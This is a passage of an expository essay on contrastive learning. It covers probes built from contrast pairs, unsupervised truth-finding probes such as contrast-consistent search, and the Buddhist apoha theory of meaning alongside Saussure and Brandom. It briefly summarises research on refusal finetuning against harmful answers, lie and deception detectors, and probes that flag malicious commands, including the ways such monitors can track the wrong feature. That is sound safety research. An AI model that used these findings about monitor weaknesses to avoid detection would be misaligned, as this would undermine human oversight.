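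The benefit of the hard negatives is less clear. They reduced the number of behaviours with a harmful answer from five to two when scored by StrongREJECT, but raised it from 27 to 31 when scored by HarmBench. Simko and colleagues consider HarmBench less reliable here because its scores tend to depend on an answer's opening words. In another test, with 80 behaviours, the model trained with the plain triplet loss gave no harmful answers according to either judge, while the one trained with hard negatives gave two or three.

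In a separate test, Simko and colleagues measured the hidden states directly. They translated harmful requests and answers into five languages or changed their capitalisation at random. For each altered text, they divided the distance that finetuning had moved its hidden state by the distance it had moved the original's, then took the lowest ratio for each behaviour. A result near 1 means that finetuning affected the altered texts much as it did the originals.

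| Training loss | Average lowest ratio, cosine distance |
|---|---|
| circuit breakers | 0.49 |
| triplet loss without the term separating harmless from harmful | 0.64 |
| full triplet loss | 0.66 |
| full triplet loss with hard negatives | 0.70 |

Explicitly separating harmless from harmful states added only 0.02, and hard negatives added another 0.04. With Euclidean distance, hard negatives made no difference. In the adversarial tests, the separating term improved results on text-based attacks but worsened them on attacks that act on the model's internal vectors. These comparisons use the same harmless and harmful examples, so the differences come from the loss and not from extra data. None of them includes a model trained on harmless examples alone, so they can't show how much the excluded cases contribute.

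The triplet loss also makes the model's representations of harmful texts more alike, whatever kind of harm the texts involve. Simko and colleagues intend this, because they want uniform refusals instead of detailed answers. But it could make the model better at separating harmful from harmless text and worse at distinguishing fraud from harassment.

### Probes before and after contrastive finetuning

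Few published studies seem to run the same concept probes on a language model before and after contrastive finetuning. The closest is the synonym study by Zhang and colleagues, in which contrastive finetuning nearly removed the differences between versions of a model on sentence similarity. It did the same on 15 other tasks, including classification, where the gap shrank from as much as 18 points to at most 1.16. Neither result separates the effect of the hard negatives from that of the positives.

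Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained image encoders with synthetic hard negatives, which require no extra pictures or captions, so encoders trained with and without them can be compared on equal data. Linear classifiers fitted to the frozen encoders were slightly more accurate when training had included these negatives. This accuracy measures how easily a classifier can separate kinds of object, and it doesn't show whether a similar method would help with concepts in text.

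The answer could also depend on where a researcher places the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, which includes more than contrastive methods. Probe results for a text's authorship changed little at the text's own tokens. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, post-training reorganised the authorship information and sometimes made it harder to read. A researcher who probes only one of these positions could miss a change or mistake a new way of using the concept for a new representation of it.

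Probe accuracy may also be too high to show whether hard negatives make representations cleaner. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested linear probes for 164 distinctions at different stages of a model's training. Median accuracy was 65.3% before training, 99.8% at the first checkpoint, and 99.9% at the end.

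## Do probes built from contrast pairs find the intended concept?

A probe can be almost 100% accurate and still detect something other than the intended concept. This is a particular risk when researchers use contrasting examples to find a concept in an already trained model rather than to train the model. They write contrast pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in whether the concept is present, such as "Can I have a refund?" and "Can I have a receipt?". They then look for a direction that separates the model's activations on inputs with the concept from its activations on inputs without it.

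### From pairs to a direction

The simplest method averages the differences. If $h(x_i^+)$ and $h(x_i^-)$ are the activations for the two texts in pair $i$, usually at the last token, the difference-of-means direction is

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[h(x_i^+)-h(x_i^-)\big]=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the positives and the negatives. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two related methods. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of a single pair. Representation Engineering applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences and keeps the direction along which they vary most. A linear probe trained on the labelled texts does not need them to come in pairs.

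Suppose asking for a refund always shifts the activations by (1, 0), and politeness shifts them by (0, 1). In 90 of 100 pairs the refund request is the politer text, and in the other 10 it is the ruder one. The differences are (1, 1) in the 90 pairs and (1, −1) in the 10, so their mean is (1, 0.8). The cosine similarity between this mean and the refund direction, (1, 0), is $1/\sqrt{1.64}\approx0.78$, and adding more pairs with the same imbalance would not improve it.

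The table compares this with what other methods would find, assuming that the positives lie at (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5) and their partners at the opposite points.

| Method | Direction found | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| difference of means | (1, 0.8) | 0.78 |
| PCA on the differences, with half their signs flipped at random | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| PCA on the differences, after subtracting their mean | (0, 1) | 0 |
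| trained probe with the widest margin | (1, 0) | 1 |

Subtracting the mean removes the concept, because the concept contributes the same amount to every difference and only politeness varies. The trained probe succeeds because in ten of the 100 pairs the refund request is not politer than its partner. If it were politer in all 100, the trained probe would also return (1, 1), and no method could use these pairs to tell the two features apart.

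Real activations have thousands of dimensions and are noisier, so even a trained probe can go wrong when the data contain exceptions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) created a similar imbalance in a real language model by drawing about 90% of the examples for each of ten concepts from one group of topics. Subtracting the mean of all examples from the mean of the concept's examples then produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic's direction. These directions scored 0.306 as steering vectors, compared with 0.565 when the topics were balanced. Removing the topic's direction, which requires knowing the topics, raised the score to 0.583. A projection that used only the concept labels reached 0.543, so some of the loss can be recovered without rewriting the data.

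An imbalance can also arise from the model's own errors. Some researchers build a direction by contrasting examples a model gets right with examples it gets wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if the errors are concentrated on one label, the direction mostly separates the labels. For natural language inference, the direction then amounts to the mean activation for entailment minus the mean activation for contradiction. Adding it to the activations may push the model towards one answer without improving its reasoning. Directions found with PCA had the same problem.

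### A horse probe trained without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from features that merely accompany a concept. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary probe on ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. They call the resulting direction a concept activation vector.

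They then built deliberately misaligned probes. For "horse", they ran the ordinary probe on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, using no pictures of horses. They call the result a false-positive concept activation vector.

When tested on real horses and the other real objects, the second probes were 74% accurate on average, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

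Some of this resemblance follows from how the second probe was built. Its positives are pictures that the first probe scores highly, so they differ from ordinary negatives partly along the first probe's direction. Some of these pictures may also show things that look like horses. A cow's body is shaped somewhat like a horse's, so a probe that responds to this shape is detecting part of a horse's appearance, not just the pasture behind it. The result shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without training on the concept, but 0.62 does not measure how much ordinary probes rely on the background.

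There is more direct evidence for the role of the background. Images generated to match the ordinary "car" direction contained vegetation and stretches of road. These became much less prominent after Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part that the direction shared with the false-positive one:

$$v_{\text{cured}}=v_{\text{clf}}-(v_{\text{fp}}\cdot v_{\text{clf}})\,v_{\text{fp}}$$

Here $v_{\text{clf}}$ is the ordinary direction and $v_{\text{fp}}$ is the false-positive direction, both of length 1. If the false positives share real features of the concept, the subtraction removes those features too.

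Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds they replaced with random ones. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little a probe's output changes when an edit leaves the object in place, such as flipping the picture or adding noise. If an edit changes the activations of picture $i$ by $\Delta z_i$, and the probe's direction $v$ has length 1, the robustness over $N$ pictures is

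$$R=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\|\Delta z_i\|}$$

The table gives results from further runs, in which guessing would be 50% accurate. The last two probes learned from object outlines instead of yes-or-no labels.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
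| trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The ordinary classifier was barely better than guessing once the background was no longer informative. ResNet50 could account for some of this drop if it recognises objects less well against strange backgrounds. But the probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same pictures, so the choice of probe also matters.

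The robustness score is informative only for a probe that is also accurate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly any change, so it would score close to 1 without detecting the concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 10 to 250. The trained classifiers kept improving, while the difference-of-means directions did well with few examples but didn't improve with more. The reason is probably the same as in the politeness example. If a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 positives, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a trained probe can adjust its boundary to fit that exception.

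These experiments used only images, and text has no outline to compare with a probe's evidence. Comparable tests on text might change its spelling, capitalisation or language. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest training probes on such variations, but warn that a test loses its value if the probe was trained on the same kind of edit.

Language-model probes also depend heavily on their training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception and found that they differed most in the make-up of their training data. One probe used a single contrast pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and "no". Such a pair can't separate honesty from agreement, or from the word "yes".

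### Negatives that lack the concept and negatives at its opposite pole

Contrast pairs can define the wrong concept even if nothing irrelevant varies within them. A negative may be a related text that lacks the concept or a text that expresses its opposite, and the two can give different directions. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, allows both in its definition of a negative dataset.

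Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied how concept directions change from layer to layer in 29 language models. He computed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts, using about 250 pairs of model-written sentences per concept. The negatives were supposed to be related sentences without the concept. For a companion study, 31 people checked a sample of 180 pairs, and 119 pairs (66%) passed as clean.

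The pairs were good for 14 of the 17 concepts. They were worst for "moral valence", where none of the ten sampled pairs passed. The positives were morally good and the negatives were morally bad, but the negatives should have been morally neutral. The pairs for "causation" and "deception" had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Opposites can express the same concept. For example, helping a stranger and robbing one both have moral valence, while a weather report has none. A representation might record whether a text has moral content in its first coordinate and whether that content is good or bad in its second.

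| Contrast | Difference | What the direction detects |
|---|---|---|
| kind act (1, 1) minus cruel act (1, −1) | (0, 2) | good against bad |
| kind act (1, 1) minus weather report (0, 0) | (1, 1) | a mixture of both |
| average of both acts (1, 0) minus weather report (0, 0) | (1, 0) | moral content |

Contrasting a good act with a cruel one cancels out moral content, because both texts have it. Replacing the cruel act with a weather report doesn't isolate moral content either, because moral content and goodness then always occur together. Only a third contrast isolates moral content, with both good and cruel acts as positives and a text without moral content as the negative.

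Neither accuracy nor an intervention on the activations would reveal the mistake. As Henry points out, a probe can separate antonyms perfectly. He also removed each concept's direction from the activations, which eliminated 66.3% of the separation between positive and negative texts on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. But this test uses the same two kinds of text that produced the direction, so a direction that separates good from bad would pass it too.

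Henry's main comparison also came out the same with or without the three doubtful concepts. In 69.2% of cases, a direction taken after it had largely stopped changing between layers did better than one taken where the separation peaked. This supports his claim that contrast pairs produce stable directions, but it can't show that those directions match the concepts they are named after. Henry concludes that only human ratings can show this.

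About 72% of Henry's original pairs for "exfiltration" (the theft of data) had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the swapped pairs are otherwise typical, the mean difference is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the correct one, so it points in the opposite direction and is less than half as long. Correcting the labels fixes this, but fixing opposite-pole pairs requires different texts.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter check. Human annotators, without help from language models, rated which standards each pair involved, to keep breaches of etiquette from being counted as moral wrongs. Their ratings confirmed 80 of 89 moral pairs and 22 of 24 etiquette pairs.

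Opposite-pole pairs are sometimes the right choice. A developer who wants to steer a reply from rude to polite needs the direction from one pole to the other. But that direction would be poor at detecting whether a text is about manners.

### Looking for truth without labels

All these methods require someone to decide which text is the positive example. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this requirement for the concept of truth. They hoped to find out what a model represents as true even when its answers are wrong, or when people can't check them.

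Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One must be true and the other false, but CCS is not given labels showing which is which. The activations of the two texts also differ because of the words "Yes" and "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. If about half the correct answers are "Yes", this largely preserves the difference between true and false texts, because each group contains about as many true texts as false ones.

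A linear probe then turns each adjusted activation into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\ell_{\text{CCS}}=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The second term would not be enough alone, since it is also zero when the probe rates both texts as certainly false.

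The probe answers a question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$. The loss doesn't determine whether a high average means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave higher accuracy.

On ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% over five models. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any preference for one option, were 67.2% accurate, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt for the model UnifiedQA began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, EleutherAI, an AI research group, reports in a blog post that CCS's results vary considerably between runs, datasets and models.

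### The most salient feature

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would give a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can have zero loss. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$ has probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

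The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute the property from the activations, or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods, PCA and k-means clustering, then did no better than guessing at whether the reviews were positive. PCA and k-means detected the appended word instead, and so did many CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

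This result is surprising because both texts in a pair contain the same inserted word, so if the word changed both texts' activations in the same way, its effect would cancel out when a method compares them. The probe can use the word only if "positive" and "negative" affect the activations differently after "Banana" than after "Shed", and matching the two texts does not remove this kind of interaction.

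A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt stated, at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them learned her opinion on the questions where her view mattered.

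Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They also note an earlier calculation by Emmons that PCA on the contrast pairs is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The pairs therefore seem to account for most of CCS's performance, with the consistency loss adding little.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting averages removes the most salient difference, the wording of the answer, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar pairs first and then subtracting the averages within each group.

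*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) extended these tests to more realistic data and more methods, including few-shot prompting and "easy-to-hard" probes. These probes are trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied to harder claims.

They first added irrelevant features to solutions of GSM8K math problems and measured how well the methods, run on Llama 3.1 8B, identified the correct solution. When a character in the prompt agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. This pattern fits the idea that more salient features reduce accuracy more.

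The political statements in the LIAR dataset already contained the competing features. When the prompt was about political stance, every method predicted political stance. When it was about factual correctness, every method except groups of PCA probes still matched the labels for political stance better than those for factual correctness. This included the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on statements that people had labelled true or false. Correct labels for one kind of statement evidently didn't prevent the probe from finding a different feature in another kind.

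Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced training sets. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the two averages should remove truth together with the wording. CCS and PCA got significantly worse on mathematics when trained only on correct solutions. Surprisingly, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when trained only on incorrect solutions.

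A more practical test was detecting malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random safe example above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 with the 8B model.

The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the value judgements. The methods gave about equally confident scores to both, even when they separated correct from incorrect solutions well. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy examples to CCS, helped in some tests but not reliably. The clustering remedy was tried on only some of the datasets and didn't change the overall conclusions.

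Researchers could detect the failures in these experiments because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that nobody would have those answers where unsupervised methods would be most useful, so a probe could track the wrong feature without anyone noticing.

### What better-matched pairs can repair

Balancing the pairs can remove a misleading feature that changes more often in one direction than the other. In the politeness example, adding 80 pairs in which the refund request is the ruder text would bring the mean difference to (1, 0). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where an age direction computed mostly from old men also changes gender. To prevent this, its method prompts a language model for balanced pairs.

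Researchers can deliberately balance only the features they have noticed. Minimal edits also remove unnoticed features, because most of what the two texts share cancels out, but they can remove too much. Moral content disappeared from the good-against-bad pairs because both texts shared it, and incomplete edits taught text classifiers to ignore useful features for the same reason. Closer matching would not restore the moral content, since two sentences that differ only in "kind" and "cruel" are already almost identical.

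The two texts in a CCS pair are about as closely matched as text can be, differing only in a single word or label at the end. The method's predictions still tracked Alice's opinion, because nothing identified truth as the feature to look for. Correct labels for the same reviews would have helped, because Alice's opinion was random and matched them only about half the time.

Good pairs also can't give a concept a clean direction if the model's representation of that concept overlaps with another, such as refunds with purchases. Texts about purchases that don't ask for a refund can reveal this overlap, but it may not show up in pairs where both texts involve the same purchase.

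Steering can also reveal such overlaps. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) computed directions from about 50 pairs per behaviour. It accepted a set of prompts only if steering towards a behaviour changed that behaviour, and the change was at least 1.5 times the largest effect in a comparison with the other behaviours. This can catch a direction that affects an unintended behaviour, but only if that behaviour is measured.

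Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that hard negatives might make probes more robust, but leave this to future work. Judging by the politeness example, a few hard negatives would help a trained probe more than they would help a difference-of-means probe.

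## Can the meaning of a concept consist in what it excludes?

A hard negative can help a learner find a concept's boundary without being part of the concept's meaning. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a term's meaning consists in what it rules out or differs from. The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga developed one version in India around the year 500, and his successor Dharmakīrti revised it. Much later, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure and the American philosopher Robert Brandom reached related views in other ways.

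### "Cow" as "not non-cow"

Dignāga's theory takes its name from *apoha*, Sanskrit for "exclusion". The word "cow" picks out cows by setting them apart from horses, pots and everything else that isn't a cow, so the theory needs no real property of cowness that all cows share. According to McAllister's *Ratnakīrti's Proof of Exclusion*, the central claim of the whole tradition is that judgements of similarity rest on how things differ from other things, not on anything real that they have in common.

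Dignāga reached this view by eliminating the alternatives. Pind (2009), in *Dignāga's Philosophy of Language*, lists the four theories Dignāga rejected: that a general word denotes individual things, a general property, the connection between the two, or a thing that has the property. The first fails, for example, because there are countless cows and nobody could learn the word "cow" by meeting them all. Dignāga then declared exclusion the settled answer, although, as Pind points out, he had given no formal proof of it.

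Part of the theory concerns how people learn words. Taber (2024), in *Apoha for Beginners*, takes the main idea to be that we connect a word with its meaning more by noticing what people don't use it for than what they do. Dignāga modelled this on his account of evidence, which Prueitt (2023) sets out in the encyclopedia article *Apoha*. Smoke is good evidence of fire on a hill if it is present on that hill, accompanies fire in at least one similar case, and is absent from every case where there is no fire.

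A child who has never heard anyone call a horse a cow has indirect negative evidence of the kind Johnson discusses in connection with Gold's theorem. The child can learn from this absence only if people would have said "cow" in front of a horse had the word applied.

Dignāga thought that a word excludes only some other words. In *The Apoha Theory of Dignāga*, Katsura reconstructs the rules from a hierarchy of terms. Existing things divide into substances, qualities and actions; substances divide into earthen things, watery things and so on; and earthen things include trees and pots. A word directly excludes its neighbours at the same level, and also excludes whatever the words above it directly exclude. The table applies these rules to the terms Katsura lists.

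| Word | Excludes directly | Excludes because of the words above it |
|---|---|---|
| substance | quality, action | non-existent |
| earthen | watery | quality, action, non-existent |
| tree | pot | watery, quality, action, non-existent |

"Tree" doesn't exclude "earthen", because every tree is earthen. "Earthen" leaves open whether something is a tree. Synonyms don't exclude each other either, but next-token training treats them as if they did when it counts "attached" as wrong because the text happened to use "placed".

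### Saussure on value

Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) distinguishes what a word signifies from its value. French *mouton* can signify the same thing as English "sheep", but it has a different value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Similarly, a Sanskrit plural excludes pairs because Sanskrit has a separate dual form for them, while a French plural includes them. If a language lost one of several near-synonyms, the remaining ones would come to cover what it had meant.

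From such cases Saussure concluded that a language contains only differences, without positive terms. People often quote this claim without his qualification that it applies to sounds and concepts only when we consider each separately. In his view, the complete sign, which joins a sound to a concept, is positive, and signs are opposed to one another rather than merely different.

The pairing of words with concepts matters as much as the differences within each set. A learner who knew how every French word differs in sound from every other, and how every concept differs from every other, would still not know that *mouton* means "sheep". Image-text models learn which text goes with which image from their positive pairs.

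### Brandom on incompatibility

In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom explains the content of a claim partly or wholly by the claims it is incompatible with. Two claims are incompatible if committing to one takes away a speaker's entitlement to the other. For example, someone who says a coin is circular isn't entitled to say it is triangular. Brandom treats red and square as merely different, because a thing can be both.

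Incompatibility is enough to define entailment. Simplified to single claims, let $I(p)$ be the set of claims incompatible with $p$. Then

$$p\ \text{entails}\ q\quad\text{if and only if}\quad I(q)\subseteq I(p)$$

In Brandom's example, "Pedro is a donkey" entails "Pedro is a mammal" because everything that rules out Pedro being a mammal, such as his being a prime number, also rules out his being a donkey.

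Dignāga's table also fits Brandom's definition of entailment. "Earthen" excludes everything that "substance" excludes, and "tree" excludes everything that "earthen" excludes. So by Brandom's definition, being a tree entails being earthen, which entails being a substance. The two philosophers differ over more distant terms. A colour is a kind of quality, and "earthen" excludes "quality", so Brandom's definition makes "earthen" incompatible with "colour" too. But Katsura reports that for Dignāga, "earthen" disregards "colour" rather than excluding it.

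Both accounts have trouble with the most general terms in the hierarchy. Dignāga's highest term is "knowable", which has no neighbours and so excludes nothing. If meaning is exclusion, "knowable" should have no content, and it should mean the same as any other word that applies to everything. Uddyotakara, an early critic from the rival Nyāya school, made a similar objection using the word "all".

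### Kumārila's circle

The best-known objection to apoha comes from Kumārila, a philosopher of the Mīmāṃsā school, which held that words denote real universals. *The Tattvasangraha* (trans. Jha, 1937), an eighth-century Buddhist work, quotes the objection to answer it. Kumārila argues that to exclude the non-cow, a person must already know what the non-cow is. But the non-cow is just the negation of the cow, so the person must first know the cow. If the cow is in turn only the negation of the non-cow, each depends on the other and the person can't come to know either. If the person instead knows the cow in some positive way, exclusion is unnecessary.

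The difficulty becomes clearer in terms of sets. Let $C$ be the cows in a field and $N$ the non-cows. The theory then offers two equations:

$$C=\text{everything outside }N\qquad\qquad N=\text{everything outside }C$$

These equations are consistent, but every set satisfies them. With ten animals in the field, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to choose $C$, each with a matching $N$, and the horses fit as well as the cows do. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about contrast-consistent search has the same form, since any yes-or-no property could meet that method's consistency requirement.

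*Slokavārtika*, a modern study of Kumārila's book of the same name, calls his second argument "rather ingenious". The non-cows include horses and the non-horses include cows, but the two collections are otherwise the same. So if a word's meaning consists in what it excludes, "cow" and "horse" should mean almost the same thing.

In logic, what a concept excludes distinguishes it from other concepts as sharply as what it includes. Suppose there are 10,000 things, of which 100 are cows and 100 are horses. The sets of cows and horses differ on 200 things, and so do the sets of non-cows and non-horses. But 9,800 of the 9,900 non-cows, or 99%, are also non-horses, so a teacher who explained "cow" by pointing at random non-cows would show almost the same things as one who explained "horse" by pointing at random non-horses. Among the non-cows, only the horses separate "cow" from "cow or horse", which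 is the argument for hard negatives.

### Dharmakīrti's way out

Dharmakīrti, whom scholars place in the sixth or seventh century, kept exclusion but gave it a starting point outside language. In his view, every real thing is unique and differs from endlessly many others, so people could classify it in endlessly many ways. They choose one because of what things do. Someone who wants milk learns from experience that certain animals provide it, and comes to treat those animals as the same. As Prueitt explains, this person ignores the differences among the cows because they don't affect the goal. That leaves the difference between the cows and everything that would not provide milk.

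This breaks the circle because a person can notice which animals give milk before having a concept of cow or non-cow. In the set notation, the shared effect selects one of the 1,024 possible sets, and $N$ is whatever is left. The Tattvasangraha argues similarly. According to the translation in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, people form distinct judgements about cows and about non-cows without needing one to form the other, and the speaker chooses only the word. The Tibetan scholar Sakya Pandita later proposed that a learner grasps cow and non-cow at once.

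A critic can ask what makes the effects the same, since no two pails of milk are identical. Dharmakīrti replied that several different plants can each bring down a fever without sharing some further entity that does the curing, and that several different animals can likewise each cause an observer to judge "cow". His explanation ends with the fact that they have this effect. A realist may suspect that having this effect is itself a shared property, and this objection is hard to answer because the reply needs the animals to be alike in what they cause.

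The differences a person ignores also depend on the person. In one of Dharmakīrti's examples, an ascetic who comes to a graveyard to meditate on death finds a human corpse, while a dog finds food. The dog ignores the difference between the body and the dead bird it ate the day before. Both judgements are correct in Dharmakīrti's sense, since each tracks what the body can do for the one judging. The search query "3 fairy tales" raised the same problem, because a parent and a teacher would exclude different texts.

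Modern specialists weigh the circularity objection differently. *Slokavārtika* counts it among Kumārila's most formidable arguments. Taber points to a related problem that Kumārila raised: if people know exclusions only through language and inference, it is unclear how they could first become acquainted with one. But Prueitt recommends a chapter by Pascale Hugon on why a later critic's version of the objection fails. *Reevaluating Dignāga's Apoha Theory* (2023) reports a continuing dispute over what causes the exclusion in Dignāga's original version of the theory, so scholars don't fully agree on what Kumārila was attacking.

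Dharmakīrti's answer works as an account of how people acquire concepts, but it explains acquisition mainly by the effects that things share. Exclusion describes the concept that results. That was enough for his purpose of explaining general words without real universals. His answer doesn't support the idea that a learner could get a concept from exclusions alone.

### What distances settle

Vectors are useful for testing these ideas because nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. Rotating the invented bank-query vectors by 90 degrees turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3) and (4, 3) into (−3, 4). Every coordinate changes, but the cosine similarity between the refund request and the complaint is still 24/25.

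The distances between points also contain everything about their arrangement except where it sits and which way it faces. To see why, choose one point as the origin, and let $d_{0i}$ be the distance from it to point $i$. The dot product of any two other points is then

$$x_i\cdot x_j=\tfrac12\big(d_{0i}^2+d_{0j}^2-d_{ij}^2\big)$$

With the refund request as the origin, the complaint lies at (1, −1) and the request to reverse a purchase at (9, 1). Their squared distances from the origin are 2 and 82, and the squared distance between them is 68. The formula gives ½(2 + 82 − 68) = 8, which is their dot product. A full set of dot products determines the vectors up to rotation and reflection, so the pairwise distances determine the whole arrangement up to rotation, reflection and translation.

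This favours a relational view of meaning such as Saussure's. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes a similar position on language models, that the interesting properties belong to the geometry the vectors form together rather than to any single vector. He cites evidence that the geometries of different languages are similar enough for researchers to align them without a dictionary and then use the alignment to find translations. The relations among the words of one language evidently can carry enough information to match them with the words of another.

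This supports Saussure only in part, for two reasons. First, translating all the points preserves the distances between them but can change their cosine similarities, which depend on the origin, so an encoder that compares texts by cosine uses more than those distances. Second, and more importantly, a distance records closeness as much as difference. If two texts lie 0.1 apart, the encoder treats them as nearly the same. The reconstruction works because some distances are small and others large. If we knew only that all the texts differ, we could conclude only that no two points coincide.

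### An objective that only repels

A training objective based only on difference would push every text away from every other. Any even spread satisfies it, regardless of which text ends up where, as in the earlier example of Wang and Isola's uniformity loss with four bank queries at the points of the compass. Ten texts can be evenly spaced around a circle in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and all of them score equally well on the objective.

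This is a geometric version of Kumārila's circle. Everything differs from everything else in all of the arrangements, so difference can't determine which one makes the two refund requests neighbours. A real encoder's arrangement wouldn't be random, because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and texts that share many words may stay close together. But then the similarity comes from the inputs and the network's design, not from the repulsion.

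Selective repulsion, by contrast, can group examples of the same kind without any attraction between them. Suppose there are two refund requests and two complaints, and training pushes apart only the pairs that contain one of each. The best arrangement puts both refund requests at one point of the circle and both complaints at the opposite point, because every repelled pair is then as far apart as possible.

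Brandom and Dignāga both describe exclusion as selective, so the argument from pure repulsion applies to the slogan that there are only differences, not to their views. The extra information enters when someone decides that the two refund requests should not repel each other, because that decision marks them as belonging together, much as a positive pair would. Dharmakīrti's milk-seeker makes the same decision by ignoring the differences among cows.

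Language models learn which words have similar meanings largely from the contexts those words share. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, explains the hypothesis behind distributional semantics, that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Word2vec, an influential method from 2013, hides words in a sentence and trains a small network to predict them. Although training penalises wrong guesses, "refund" and "reimbursement" receive similar vectors because they fit many of the same gaps.

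### Subtracting one meaning from another

Dominic Widdows proposed a way to compute "not" with vectors in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (2003). He wanted search engines to handle queries such as "web NOT internet", from someone interested in spiders. His method removes from the vector $a$ its projection on the unwanted vector $b$:

$$a\ \text{NOT}\ b=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b$$

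For $a=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $b=(1,\,0)$, the dot product is 0.8, so the result is (0.8, 0.6) − (0.8, 0) = (0, 0.6). This vector is at right angles to $b$, so their cosine similarity is 0. Widdows reported that the method reduced occurrences of the unwanted term's synonyms and neighbours by up to 76% compared with discarding documents that contain the term.

The operation works well when a word has two unrelated senses and the user wants to remove one, but badly when two concepts exclude each other and still have much in common. Suppose the same two vectors stand for "cow" and "horse", where the first coordinate records whether something is a farm animal and the second whether it relates to dairy. The table shows what happens to the neighbours of "cow" when we subtract "horse".

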